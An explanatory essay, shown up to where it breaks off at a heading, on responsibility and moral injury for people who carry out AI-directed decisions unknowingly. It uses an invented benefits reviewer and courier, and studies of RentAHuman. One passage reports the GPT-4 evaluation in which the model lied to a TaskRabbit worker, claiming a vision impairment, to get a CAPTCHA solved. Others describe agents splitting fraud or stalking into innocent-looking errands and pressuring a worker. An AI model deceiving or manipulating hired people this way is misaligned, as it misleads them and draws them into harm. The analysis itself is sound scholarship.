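# People who carry out AI-directed decisions without understanding them: control, responsibility and moral injury

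## What it means to carry out an AI's decision without understanding it

People now carry out AI-directed actions, which are actions that an AI system recommended, assigned or ordered. A caseworker confirms a recommendation, a guard fires at a target that software picked out, and a gig worker runs an errand for a client that turns out to be a program. The person who performs such an action often does not know why the system chose it, and sometimes does not know its purpose either. Someone who carries out part of an action without knowing its purpose is an unwitting participant, or informally a pawn. When harm follows, somebody has to work out whether that person had any real control, how far to blame them, and what to do if learning about their role does them lasting damage. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and clinicians have all worked on parts of that problem, though mostly for other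 groups, especially soldiers.

### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. In the first, a reviewer in a benefits office uses a decision-support system, which is software whose recommendations a person must formally approve. The system recommends stopping payments to particular claimants. For each one, she sees a name, a claim number and the recommendation, but no reasons, and she presses approve or reject. She reviews 120 claimants an hour, or one every thirty seconds. Some of the people she cuts off were entitled to the money.

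A courier takes jobs through an app from an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools, send messages and pay people. It pays him to photograph a shopfront and, a few days later, to collect a parcel and leave it in a locker. Weeks later he learns that both errands served a fraud. The photograph gave a fake seller a real-looking address, and the parcel held the proceeds.

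The reviewer has formal authority but does not understand the decisions she approves. Payments stop only with her approval, and her name is on the record. The courier has neither authority nor understanding. He agreed to two small jobs but had no say in the scheme they were part of.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility for an action, in the sense of being open to praise or blame for it, depends on two conditions. The person must have acted freely enough (the control condition) and been aware, in the ways that count, of what they were doing (the knowledge or "epistemic" condition). On the usual view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each condition is necessary and the two together are enough.

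In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blaming him seems inappropriate. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly need to be aware of his action under an appropriate description, its moral significance, its consequences, and an alternative open to him. Philosophers dispute the details of all four requirements, and some deny that blameworthiness requires awareness at all.

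The courier's case resembles that of John and the supposed light switch. The courier knew that he was photographing a shop but not that he was contributing to a fraud. Because he was unaware of his action under the description that matters, he also could not see that it was wrong or what its consequences would be. He controlled the errands, since he took both jobs freely and could have turned them down. But he had no control over the fraud, which he could not see, change or stop, so he met neither the awareness condition nor the control condition for it.

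The reviewer has control on paper, because the reject button works, but she clearly lacks knowledge. She knows that she is stopping a payment and what losing one does to a household, but not whether any given person is entitled to the money. Still, at 120 names an hour, she can hardly believe that the system is never wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a general suspicion is enough to blame her. Some hold that a person must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result, so the reviewer is not to blame for an eviction that never crossed her mind. Others require only a belief that someone might come to harm, so she may be to blame if she expected that somebody would go short.

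Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, but some treat knowledge as a component of control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in its notes to the entry. The reviewer's case also makes the second view attractive, because someone who cannot tell a sound recommendation from a bad one can approve or block it but has no basis for choosing which to do.

Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. If John had walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers would blame him for not knowing. The same could be true of a courier who ignores a warning, or a reviewer who never asks how often the system makes mistakes.

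### Ideas from the study of automation

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, the phrase generally means that humans should ultimately remain in control of military operations that use AI, and morally responsible for them. There is little agreement beyond that, and advisers to the Dutch government found no shared international definition except that human judgement should always be preserved. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its outcome leads back to at least one person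 in the chain of design and use. Heijnen and colleagues give the example of a guard who orders rapid-fire guns to shoot at vehicles approaching a military base. A commander had earlier authorised the guns and the zone they cover, so much of the control lay in those earlier choices. The same applies in civilian offices, where whoever set the reviewer's rate at 120 an hour had affected how much control she would have before she started work.

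Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, in research on automated aids that included work with airline pilots. The idea applies to the reviewer only if she has something to check the output against. She may be showing the bias if the claimant's file is one click away and she stops opening it. If no file is available, an investigator can learn from her approval how her job was designed, but very little about her psychology. The idea hardly applies to the courier, who received only an address and a fee and had no judgement to test.

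A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, whose behaviour their makers and operators cannot fully predict, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Trystan Goetze derives the gap from the two conditions above. Nobody had control if the system decided without anyone's approval, and nobody had the knowledge if its decision could not be predicted. Even where several people meet both conditions to some degree, a large organisation may spread their contributions so widely that each person has only a very small share of the responsibility. Requiring a reviewer's approval appears to close the gap, because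 an identifiable person has now approved the decision, but theories of the gap disagree about whether she is the right person to answer for it.

### Two definitions of moral injury

Besides any blame from other people, the reviewer and the courier may come to blame themselves or whoever put them in that position. Research on moral injury studies this kind of blame.

The term "moral injury" comes from Jonathan Shay, for twenty years the only psychiatrist in a small Boston programme for Vietnam veterans. He drew on his patients' stories and on the *Iliad*, where Agamemnon publicly dishonours Achilles, his best fighter, by seizing his prize. In *Moral Injury* (2014), Shay defines the term as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. All three parts must be present. He saw lasting damage to his patients' trust and character. People with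 this damage come to expect harm and humiliation from others, and they strike first, withdraw or deceive.

*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) gave the definition on which most clinical research now builds. It defined potentially morally injurious experiences as perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". These experiences are only potentially injurious because many people go through one without lasting harm, just as many people go through a frightening event without developing a disorder. On this account, the outcome depends largely on how the person explains the act to themselves. People who attribute it to a permanent flaw in their own character feel ashamed and hide from those who might have corrected that view, while people who attribute it to exceptional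 circumstances have a better chance of repair.

Shay wrote that the two definitions differ in who commits the violation, which is a powerholder in his own and the injured person in the 2009 one. The 2009 wording is broader than that, since it also covers witnessing and learning about what others did. But Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, a review of the state of the science, concedes that the 2009 paper dealt only with the aftermath of a person's own transgressions, so its theory was narrower than its definition. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes a further problem, a shift of attention from broken relationships to damage inside the person. In a benefits office, that shift would lead an investigator to examine the reviewer's conscience rather than her manager's role.

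Either definition could cover the reviewer. She approved the wrongful stops herself, which fits Litz and colleagues' definition. If her employer knew that the system made serious errors and told her to rely on it, that also looks like betrayal by a legitimate authority, and the stakes are high for a family living on benefits.

The courier fits less easily. An AI agent that hires him through an app holds no legitimate authority over him, so Shay's definition applies only if somebody else does, perhaps the company that runs the app and accepted the agent as a client. The 2009 account by Litz and colleagues fits him better. It allows the act to clash with the person's moral expectations when it happens "or at some point afterwards", provided the person is, or becomes, aware of the clash. The courier's injury, if he has one, would begin on the day he found out. Litz and colleagues were already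 concerned with harm done in ignorance, such as a service member killing a civilian mistaken for an insurgent. *Moral Injury*, a later review by Litz and Walker (2025), begins with a man who gets out of his parked car without looking in the mirror. A child on a bicycle hits the door and dies. Litz and Walker write of people harming others "wittingly and unwittingly".

These cases show only that clinicians consider unintended harm a possible cause. They also differ from the courier's case, because the driver saw the child and knew at once the harm his door had caused, whereas the courier learns weeks later the purpose of a photograph he has probably forgotten taking. In 2009 researchers had not yet examined how learning about an atrocity affects a person, as distinct from committing or seeing one, and a courier's late discovery is even further from what they had studied.

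The evidence on moral injury is thin, and Litz calls the science immature. He counted 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in the title, of which 331, about 13 per cent, were peer-reviewed empirical studies. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* records that definitions have multiplied and spread beyond the military. An employer or a court that finds the term in a report should ask which definition the writer is using.

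### How it differs from post-traumatic stress disorder

Shay describes post-traumatic stress disorder as what happens when adaptations that made sense while other people were trying to kill you persist after the danger has passed. Nobody threatened the reviewer or the courier, so if either of them sleeps badly and avoids the shop's street, fear is unlikely to be the cause.

The main theories of the disorder reflect this origin. Litz and colleagues argued that these theories were meant to explain the effects of being harmed by others and did not cover how harming others affects the person who does it. The studies of veterans they reviewed gave some support for a separate pattern, in which taking part in atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but apparently not with the constant physical alertness that follows a threat to life. Shay disagreed in the case of betrayal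 by a leader, where he observed that the soldier's body reacts as if to a physical attack.

The difference between moral injury and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) affects treatment. Standard trauma therapies often help patients correct exaggerated beliefs. But Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) warn that guilt after a moral violation may be an accurate judgement, and that a clinician who rushes to reframe it risks dismissing what the patient has understood. They suggest asking whether the distress comes mainly from fear or from a perceived violation of what is right. Another difference may matter more for the reviewer. Experts interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* said that moral injury, unlike PTSD, needs no single traumatic event and can develop gradually. A reviewer who has approved tens of thousands of decisions may be unable to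 say which one troubles her.

*Moral engine model*, however, assumes that moral injury is often the cause of chronic post-traumatic stress, an idea it attributes to Shay's original work. It cites a study of ground-combat Marines in which morally injurious events were the only category of stressor that significantly predicted new cases eight months after deployment; combat itself did not. Because these Marines had served in a war zone, the study doesn't show whether guilt can produce the disorder without any danger in the background.

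Moral injury is not a diagnosis. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard group that worked for the change, stresses that problems in this category are legitimate reasons for clinical attention but not illnesses. A clinician who sees the courier can therefore record a moral problem without diagnosing a disorder.

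### What is new and what is old

People carried out decisions they did not understand long before AI. Officials stamped files they had not read, soldiers marched to places without knowing why, and smugglers used other people to carry their bags. Concern about computers making decisions is also decades old. Goetze cites a 1979 IBM slide stating that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

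Armies have a settled practice of holding people responsible for actions they did not choose. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, a study of autonomous weapons by a US Navy officer, compares the operator of such a weapon to a company commander. Once the commander has sent Marines out, they act on their own, yet the commander carries a moral burden for what they do and sometimes a legal one. The comparison is useful, but it makes the reviewer's position look stronger than it is. A commander has seen those Marines train, can question them afterwards and can have them punished. The reviewer has the same nominal authority over the software but can do none of this. The courier lacks even nominal authority and, like the Marines, is sent out by someone else.

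Alexander also reports that there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users psychologically, and that most of it predicts either that the weapons will spare users moral injury or that they will numb them. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, supposed on theoretical grounds that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. Alexander argues, also from theory, that the opposite is possible, because operators may become so enmeshed with the machine that they feel its acts as their own.

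AI can leave even senior people unable to explain a decision, and this does seem new. In an ordinary office, a claimant can ask the official for reasons, and a junior official can ask a senior one. The answer may be biased or false, but a person gave it, and others can challenge that person. Goetze points out that even specialists cannot explain the output of some learning systems. The reviewer's manager may understand the decision no better than she does. In the courier's case, a person may well have set the agent its goal, but possibly nobody decided on the photograph or the parcel, or knew that the courier existed.

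This changes whom people can take a grievance to. A soldier whom a superior deceived can be angry with that superior, who could perhaps apologise. Being angry with a program is no use, and it can't meaningfully apologise, so the reviewer has to turn to the people who bought it, set her pace and told her it worked, while the courier may find no one to turn to.

AI also increases the speed and reach of such directions, though this is a difference of degree. Software can issue recommendations faster than any supervisor could write them, and an agent can split a scheme into errands small enough to look innocent and give each to a different stranger. Litz and colleagues thought that most service members cope with what they do in war because of their training, the rules of engagement, the example of peers and leaders, and acceptance at home. The reviewer has at least colleagues and some kind of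 rulebook, while the courier has only an app and is probably alone when he learns what the parcel was for.

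## Establishing what the person knew and could have known

An investigator reaches the courier weeks after the errands, when everyone already knows there was a fraud. Knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they were given as more likely from the start, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. The courier can misjudge his own past in the same way, and may now remember the parcel as suspicious when he gave it no thought at the time. It is safer to establish what information he had during the job, which often survives in a listing or a message, before asking what he made of it.

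### Four ways of hiding a purpose

Sometimes a system gives no reasons even though nobody set out to hide them. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score. The officials were in much the same position as the reviewer in the benefits office. They understood what the checks were for but not why they were checking a particular family, and they could see that an explanation was missing.

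A person who does one small piece of a task may not notice that anything is missing. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb by turning knobs to keep a needle within its range. They knew they were doing secret war work, but most learned what it was for from the news about Hiroshima. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* mentions restaurant staff who had no hint that they were part of a larger task. One user's AI agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and each employee who picked up answered one question in a survey they had never agreed to join.

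RentAHuman is a site where AI agents can post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the site, describes how a stalker could use it. He tells an agent to find out everything about one person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to confirm when somebody leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is outside a house at night. The commentary gives no real case of this, but it explains why a worker could examine such a task closely and still find nothing wrong with it, since the harm comes from putting the answers together.

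In other cases the worker sees the whole task but not who it is for. Drawing a box around a car is the same work whether the customer makes maps or analyses drone footage for an army. Lee Fang reported in *The Intercept* in 2019 that Google had used gig workers to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone footage. They worked through a crowdsourcing company called Figure Eight, some for as little as a dollar an hour, and did not know they were helping to build a military system.

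An AI agent can also hide the person behind a task. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, signed up with RentAHuman. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A person promoting a startup had arranged the delivery as a marketing stunt, though the flowers were supposedly a gift from an AI.

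Finally, somebody may lie to the person. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known case of an AI system doing so. Before the model's release, evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had it contact a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. By the evaluators' own account, the model had no tool for using websites, so a researcher carried out its commands, although people often retell the story as if the model had acted unaided. The case matters here because the worker noticed something odd and asked the right question, but got a false answer.

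Two women in Malaysia were deceived far more seriously, if their account is true. On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they believed they were filming a prank. Men they took for producers had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers, so the task was familiar by the time of the killing.

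Police argued that the women must have known the substance was dangerous, because they hurried off to wash their hands. But somebody with oil on her hands after a prank would also want to wash them. A judge found enough evidence in 2018 for the trial to continue. The following year prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means, so no court ever finally decided what either of them knew. (Whether the law should treat such a person as the innocent agent of whoever sent them is a separate matter.)

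An investigator needs to know which kind of concealment was at work because it determines what the person could have learned by asking. The Dutch officials could have asked why a family had scored high, but perhaps nobody near them could have answered. Someone doing one part of a larger job may get a true but useless answer. The image labellers might have learned something from Figure Eight, which knew who its customer was. The TaskRabbit worker did ask and was told a lie, which left the worker worse off because it removed a correct doubt.

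### What workers on RentAHuman can see

RentAHuman is the closest real parallel to the courier's story. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported an early request on the site to pick up a registered package from a post office. The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, suggests sending someone to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event". The page tells clients to specify the task, the location and the proof required, but none of the four steps it describes, from posting to payment, includes stating a purpose.

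Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first systematic study of the site. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch, they downloaded the 303 postings then publicly visible. The site's server had labelled each posting by how the client connected. Clients posted 204 tasks through the ordinary website and the other 99 (32.7 per cent) through connections built for software. Of those 99, 52 used a programming key and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI systems operate external services.

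A separate label was supposed to show what kind of client had posted the task. It read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Clients could also change their display names, and one account posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Workers saw the task's description but not its aim. So a careful worker who checked the label before accepting would have either learned nothing or been misled.

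Autonomous AI systems may not have posted all 99 tasks, since a person can use a programming key directly or approve each thing an agent posts. The count can also miss automated posts, because a program can operate the ordinary website and pass for a person. The researchers therefore call their percentage a lower bound. They found signs of automation in some accounts. One posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some listings included instructions to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer. This is good evidence that software posted the tasks, but a person could still have written the whole batch beforehand.

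The study is also limited because it used a convenience sample from one site on one day, and 57.1 per cent of the postings dated from launch week, when people were trying the site out. Mehta and Deshkumar could not read private messages between clients and workers, where a worker would have asked what a job was for.

The researchers judged between one in nine and one in six of the postings abusive. The range reflects two different totals, since their six categories of abuse add up to 35 postings, while their test of screening rules counts 51. How we judge a worker depends on how much of the abuse was visible. One client wanted a software engineer to pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Anyone who took that job knew that it involved deceiving an employer. Another group of postings asked workers to phone a public library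 and confirm its opening hours. The researchers class these calls as reconnaissance because of what a similar operation could collect, but they show no resulting harm, and it is hard to see what a caller should have suspected.

Their screening rules are useful as a list of warning signs because they rely on text that the worker could also read. The rules look for requests to open accounts, shared passwords, talk of confidentiality, many places at a low price, and contact or payment outside the site. The last of these flagged 18 postings, all of which the researchers had judged abusive. Together the seven rules produced only one false alarm. They would probably do worse on new postings, since the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 postings and did not test them on others. An investigator can still use the signs to ask what was on the screen, but shouldn't treat their absence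 as proof that a task was innocent.

RentAHuman has since grown, by its own count, to more than 787,000 profiles. The start-up investor Y Combinator's page *RentAHuman* lists the company as active with a team of three. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have earned money there. Job counts need the same caution. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads in February 2026, around the time Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 postings offering 12,049 places for workers. Semafor's figure probably counts places rather than postings.

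Independent reporting also suggests that AI agents do less of the hiring than the advertising implies. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and found 676 labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot and 31 as "other". Agents identify themselves more often than in February, but nobody outside the company can verify the labels. A listing may also omit the purpose of a task even when the client is human. Somebody in Porto accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although no reason was given in the listing.

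Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site's automation for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their owners had not intended. An investigator should therefore not assume that the courier's client was an AI agent acting alone just because the app presented it that way. According to Clubic, under the platform's terms every agent has a client who remains responsible for its actions. The account, its payment details and the server's identifier are better evidence of who that client was than any name on the listing.

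An accurate label would help workers, and Bhatt argues for a duty to tell people when an AI agent directs them. But the courier could have known that a program had hired him and still have had no idea what the parcel was for.

### When not knowing is itself a fault

Even if the records show that the courier did not know about the fraud, he may be to blame for not knowing. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argued that it is much rarer than people think.

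1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from some earlier fault for which they are to blame, such as failing to ask a question.
3. They are to blame for that earlier fault only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if their ignorance of *that* was blameworthy, in which case the second step applies again.

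On this argument, the chain can stop only at a moment when the person knew that they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The courier is therefore to blame only if at some point he realised that he ought to ask about the parcel and still didn't ask. If the thought never occurred to him, he is excused, however careless he was. Rosen concluded that we should seldom be confident that anybody is to blame for anything, because moments of knowing wrongdoing are hard to identify in other people and not much easier to identify in oneself.

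Most people who resist that conclusion dispute the third step. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for failing to inform themselves if they could reasonably have been expected to do so, given their abilities and opportunities, and if the failure came from a vice such as laziness, overconfidence or lack of curiosity. They need not have been aware of failing. On his account, a reviewer who had plenty of time over a year to ask about the system's error rate, but never did because not asking was easier, would be to blame even if she never thought of asking as a duty.

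George Sher goes further in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his cases, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets distracted by a muddle there and forgets the dog. She never decided to neglect it and doesn't seem to have knowingly done anything wrong earlier, yet many people would blame her. Sher thinks they can be right, because the lapse came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her the person she is. Nomy Arpaly and others think instead that ignorance excuses people unless it shows that they cared too little about the interests of others. On this view, a courier who didn't wonder about the parcel because he trusted people would be less to blame than one who didn't wonder because he didn't care who might get hurt.

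The best reply on behalf of Zimmerman and Rosen comes, I think, from Neil Levy, and it concerns fairness.

He argued in 2009 that if nothing in a person's own view of the situation gave them reason to do what was asked of them, they could manage it only by luck. That reply is strong in the case of the courier's photograph but weaker for the reviewer, who can see on every screen that the reasons are missing and so has grounds to ask a question.

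An investigator can do much of the work without settling this dispute, because all these philosophers need to know what signs the person faced and whether the person recognized them. Almost everyone would excuse a person who had no sign and blame one who saw a sign, understood that they ought to ask and kept quiet. Philosophers disagree about a person who failed to recognize a plain sign. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse that person, while FitzPatrick or Sher might not. An investigator reporting on such a case should say that the verdict depends on a contested standard.

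How much a person ought to find out also depends on the stakes and on what they could lose by asking. A salaried official who asks a question loses a few minutes, but a gig worker may lose the job. On RentAHuman, 87 people applied to one posting that paid $15 for opening new accounts, and a client with that many applicants can ignore anyone who wants an explanation.

### Wilful blindness

Under the criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it much as if they had known. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court set two basic requirements. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Being careless or knowingly running a risk does not meet this standard.

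In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Charles Jewell, who had driven a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said that a stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave only a first name, had offered him marijuana and then offered him $100 to drive the car across the border. He denied knowing about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew of the compartment and avoided finding out what it held.

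Jewell had much more reason to be suspicious than the courier did, since the man who hired him had just tried to sell him drugs. Wilful blindness also requires more than carelessness. In 1951 the English judge Patrick Devlin distinguished shutting one's eyes to an obvious means of knowledge from merely neglecting to make the inquiries a reasonable person would make, and said that the latter generally has no place in criminal law. A finding that the courier should have been more curious is therefore not enough to establish wilful blindness. Some offences do punish negligence, however, and the rules vary between countries, so a person facing charges needs a local lawyer.

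The doctrine nearly matches the demand that Zimmerman and Rosen make, because the person's failure to look is a choice. The match is imperfect because somebody may suspect the truth and sincerely believe that looking is none of their business. Couriers have some reason to believe this, since opening other people's parcels is usually forbidden, but a suspicious courier can still ask questions or turn down the job.

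### Questions for an investigator

These questions are in the order in which the courier's answers would matter.

1. *What did the job show him on the day?* The investigator should get the original listings and messages for both errands, since clients can close or change them. If the client gave a false reason, such as photographs for a property website, the courier was lied to and his excuse is stronger. If it gave none, he was in the position of the walker in Porto.

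2. *Who did he think had hired him?* He may have believed that the client was a person because the label said so. This belief matters less than it seems to. Being wrong about whether the client was a machine is a different mistake from being wrong about the fraud, and he could have made either without the other.

3. *Did the task itself look wrong?* Photographing a shopfront does not. The parcel needs more attention: whose name was on it, whether he had to pose as the addressee, whether the fee was far too high, and whether the client moved the conversation to another app. The task can give away what a background check misses. WCPO's *Better Business Bureau warns of surge in AI job scams* describes an office manager who researched the firm offering her remote work and found a genuine company with a genuine chief executive, whose names the scammers had borrowed. She became suspicious only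 when her first assignment was to cash a $2,400 cheque, and she refused. She was the intended victim and not a tool, but the courier could have faced the same kind of clue.

4. *Did he notice at the time?* A message to a friend that evening is worth more than what he remembers now. Conduct afterwards is weak evidence when it has an innocent explanation, as with the two women who washed their hands. Leaving the locker quickly may only mean that he had another job.

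5. *What did he do about any doubt?* If he asked and received a plausible lie, he did what the TaskRabbit worker did, and it would be harsh to demand more. If he began to ask and the client pressed him with message after message, that pressure belongs in the report. If he told someone that he would rather not know, the investigator has the beginnings of a case for wilful blindness.

6. *What would a question have turned up?* A client running a fraud would probably have lied, so his silence may have made no difference to what he knew. It could still count against him if he kept silent because he suspected the answer.

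7. *When did his knowledge change?* The photograph, the parcel and any later job need separate answers. Nothing he learned weeks afterwards can make him a knowing participant in the first two. If he took a third errand from the same client after learning about the fraud, he knew what he was helping with.

On the facts given, nothing about the photograph suggested fraud, and he is not to blame for it on any of these views. Few honest clients need a stranger to move a package to a locker, but some do, so the parcel was at most a faint sign of fraud. Whether he is to blame for moving it depends on whether he noticed that the request was odd and on what he did next.

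## Testing whether the person had meaningful control

An investigator may establish that the courier knew nothing of the fraud without learning whether he could have stopped it. That question matters more for the reviewer in the benefits office, because she had a reject button. Employers and armies that have a person carry out or approve a machine's decisions usually defend the arrangement by saying that the person can refuse. People use "meaningful human control" to distinguish a power to refuse that could have changed the outcome from one that was only formal.

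### From a campaign demand to a theory

In March 2013 the British government promised Parliament that weapons systems would always operate under human control. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. Letting the aircraft fire by itself, it said, would be "only a small technical step", and could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that British policy risked being too ambiguous to mean anything. Even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets some parameters for its mission, so requiring only "human control" rules out very little.

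The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why the system suggested this object. A human must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The reviewer takes a positive action every thirty seconds and her name is on the record, but she has none of the required information, and an auditor who only counted button presses would miss this.

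UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of it. A benefits office can exploit the same ambiguity. Its managers can say they control the system because they can switch the software off or change its settings, even though nobody controls the decision about any one claimant. Anyone who claims that a process is under human control should therefore say exactly what the humans control.

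In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase clearly enough for engineers to use it in design. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a potent drug or a coercive threat doesn't meet the first requirement, and someone brainwashed by another person doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the way of deciding and applied both requirements to the person and machine together, which produced their conditions of tracking and tracing.

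### Tracking and tracing, step by step

A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change how the system behaves. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

Because the condition concerns what *would* happen, a good record does not prove that a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It gave the right answers, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

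The condition has two parts. The system must respond to the relevant facts, such as whether there are children at a target, and its behaviour must also change with the moral reasons of the people who use it. An investigator can check the benefits office in three steps:

1. Name the reason that the process is supposed to serve. Here it is that people who are entitled to money should get it.
2. Take a claimant whom the system recommends cutting off, and suppose that she is in fact entitled.
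3. Ask whether anything in the process would then have gone differently. The software might have noticed, or the reviewer might have.

The reviewer would not have noticed, because her screen shows the same name and claim number either way. If the software misses the fact too, the process does not track entitlement in cases of that kind, even if it gets many other decisions right. No process will catch every error, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

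Tracking does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what he wants, the weapon is under meaningful human control, which is part of why he is guilty.

Tracing starts from cases such as the drunk driver, who is too drunk to drive well when he hits someone but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to everyone who designs or uses a system. At least one of those people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

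The demanding part is that one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has trained them properly. Nobody means any harm, and together these people have all the understanding that tracing requires, but the condition still fails because no one person has both kinds. The same could happen in the benefits office if the supplier knows how often the software errs and the manager knows only that he will have to answer for it.

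Under this account, operators have a duty to check before starting work whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before relying on equipment that steers the aircraft away from collisions. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. The reviewer should have asked on her first day whether she could open the files. If the answer was no, or if nobody could tell her, much of the responsibility moves to those who built and ran the process.

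Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system, and a designer, manager or legislator can satisfy them. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the person who carries out its decisions has none. An investigator can't conclude anything about the reviewer from a finding that "humans were in control" unless the finding identifies those humans.

### Near and distant reasons

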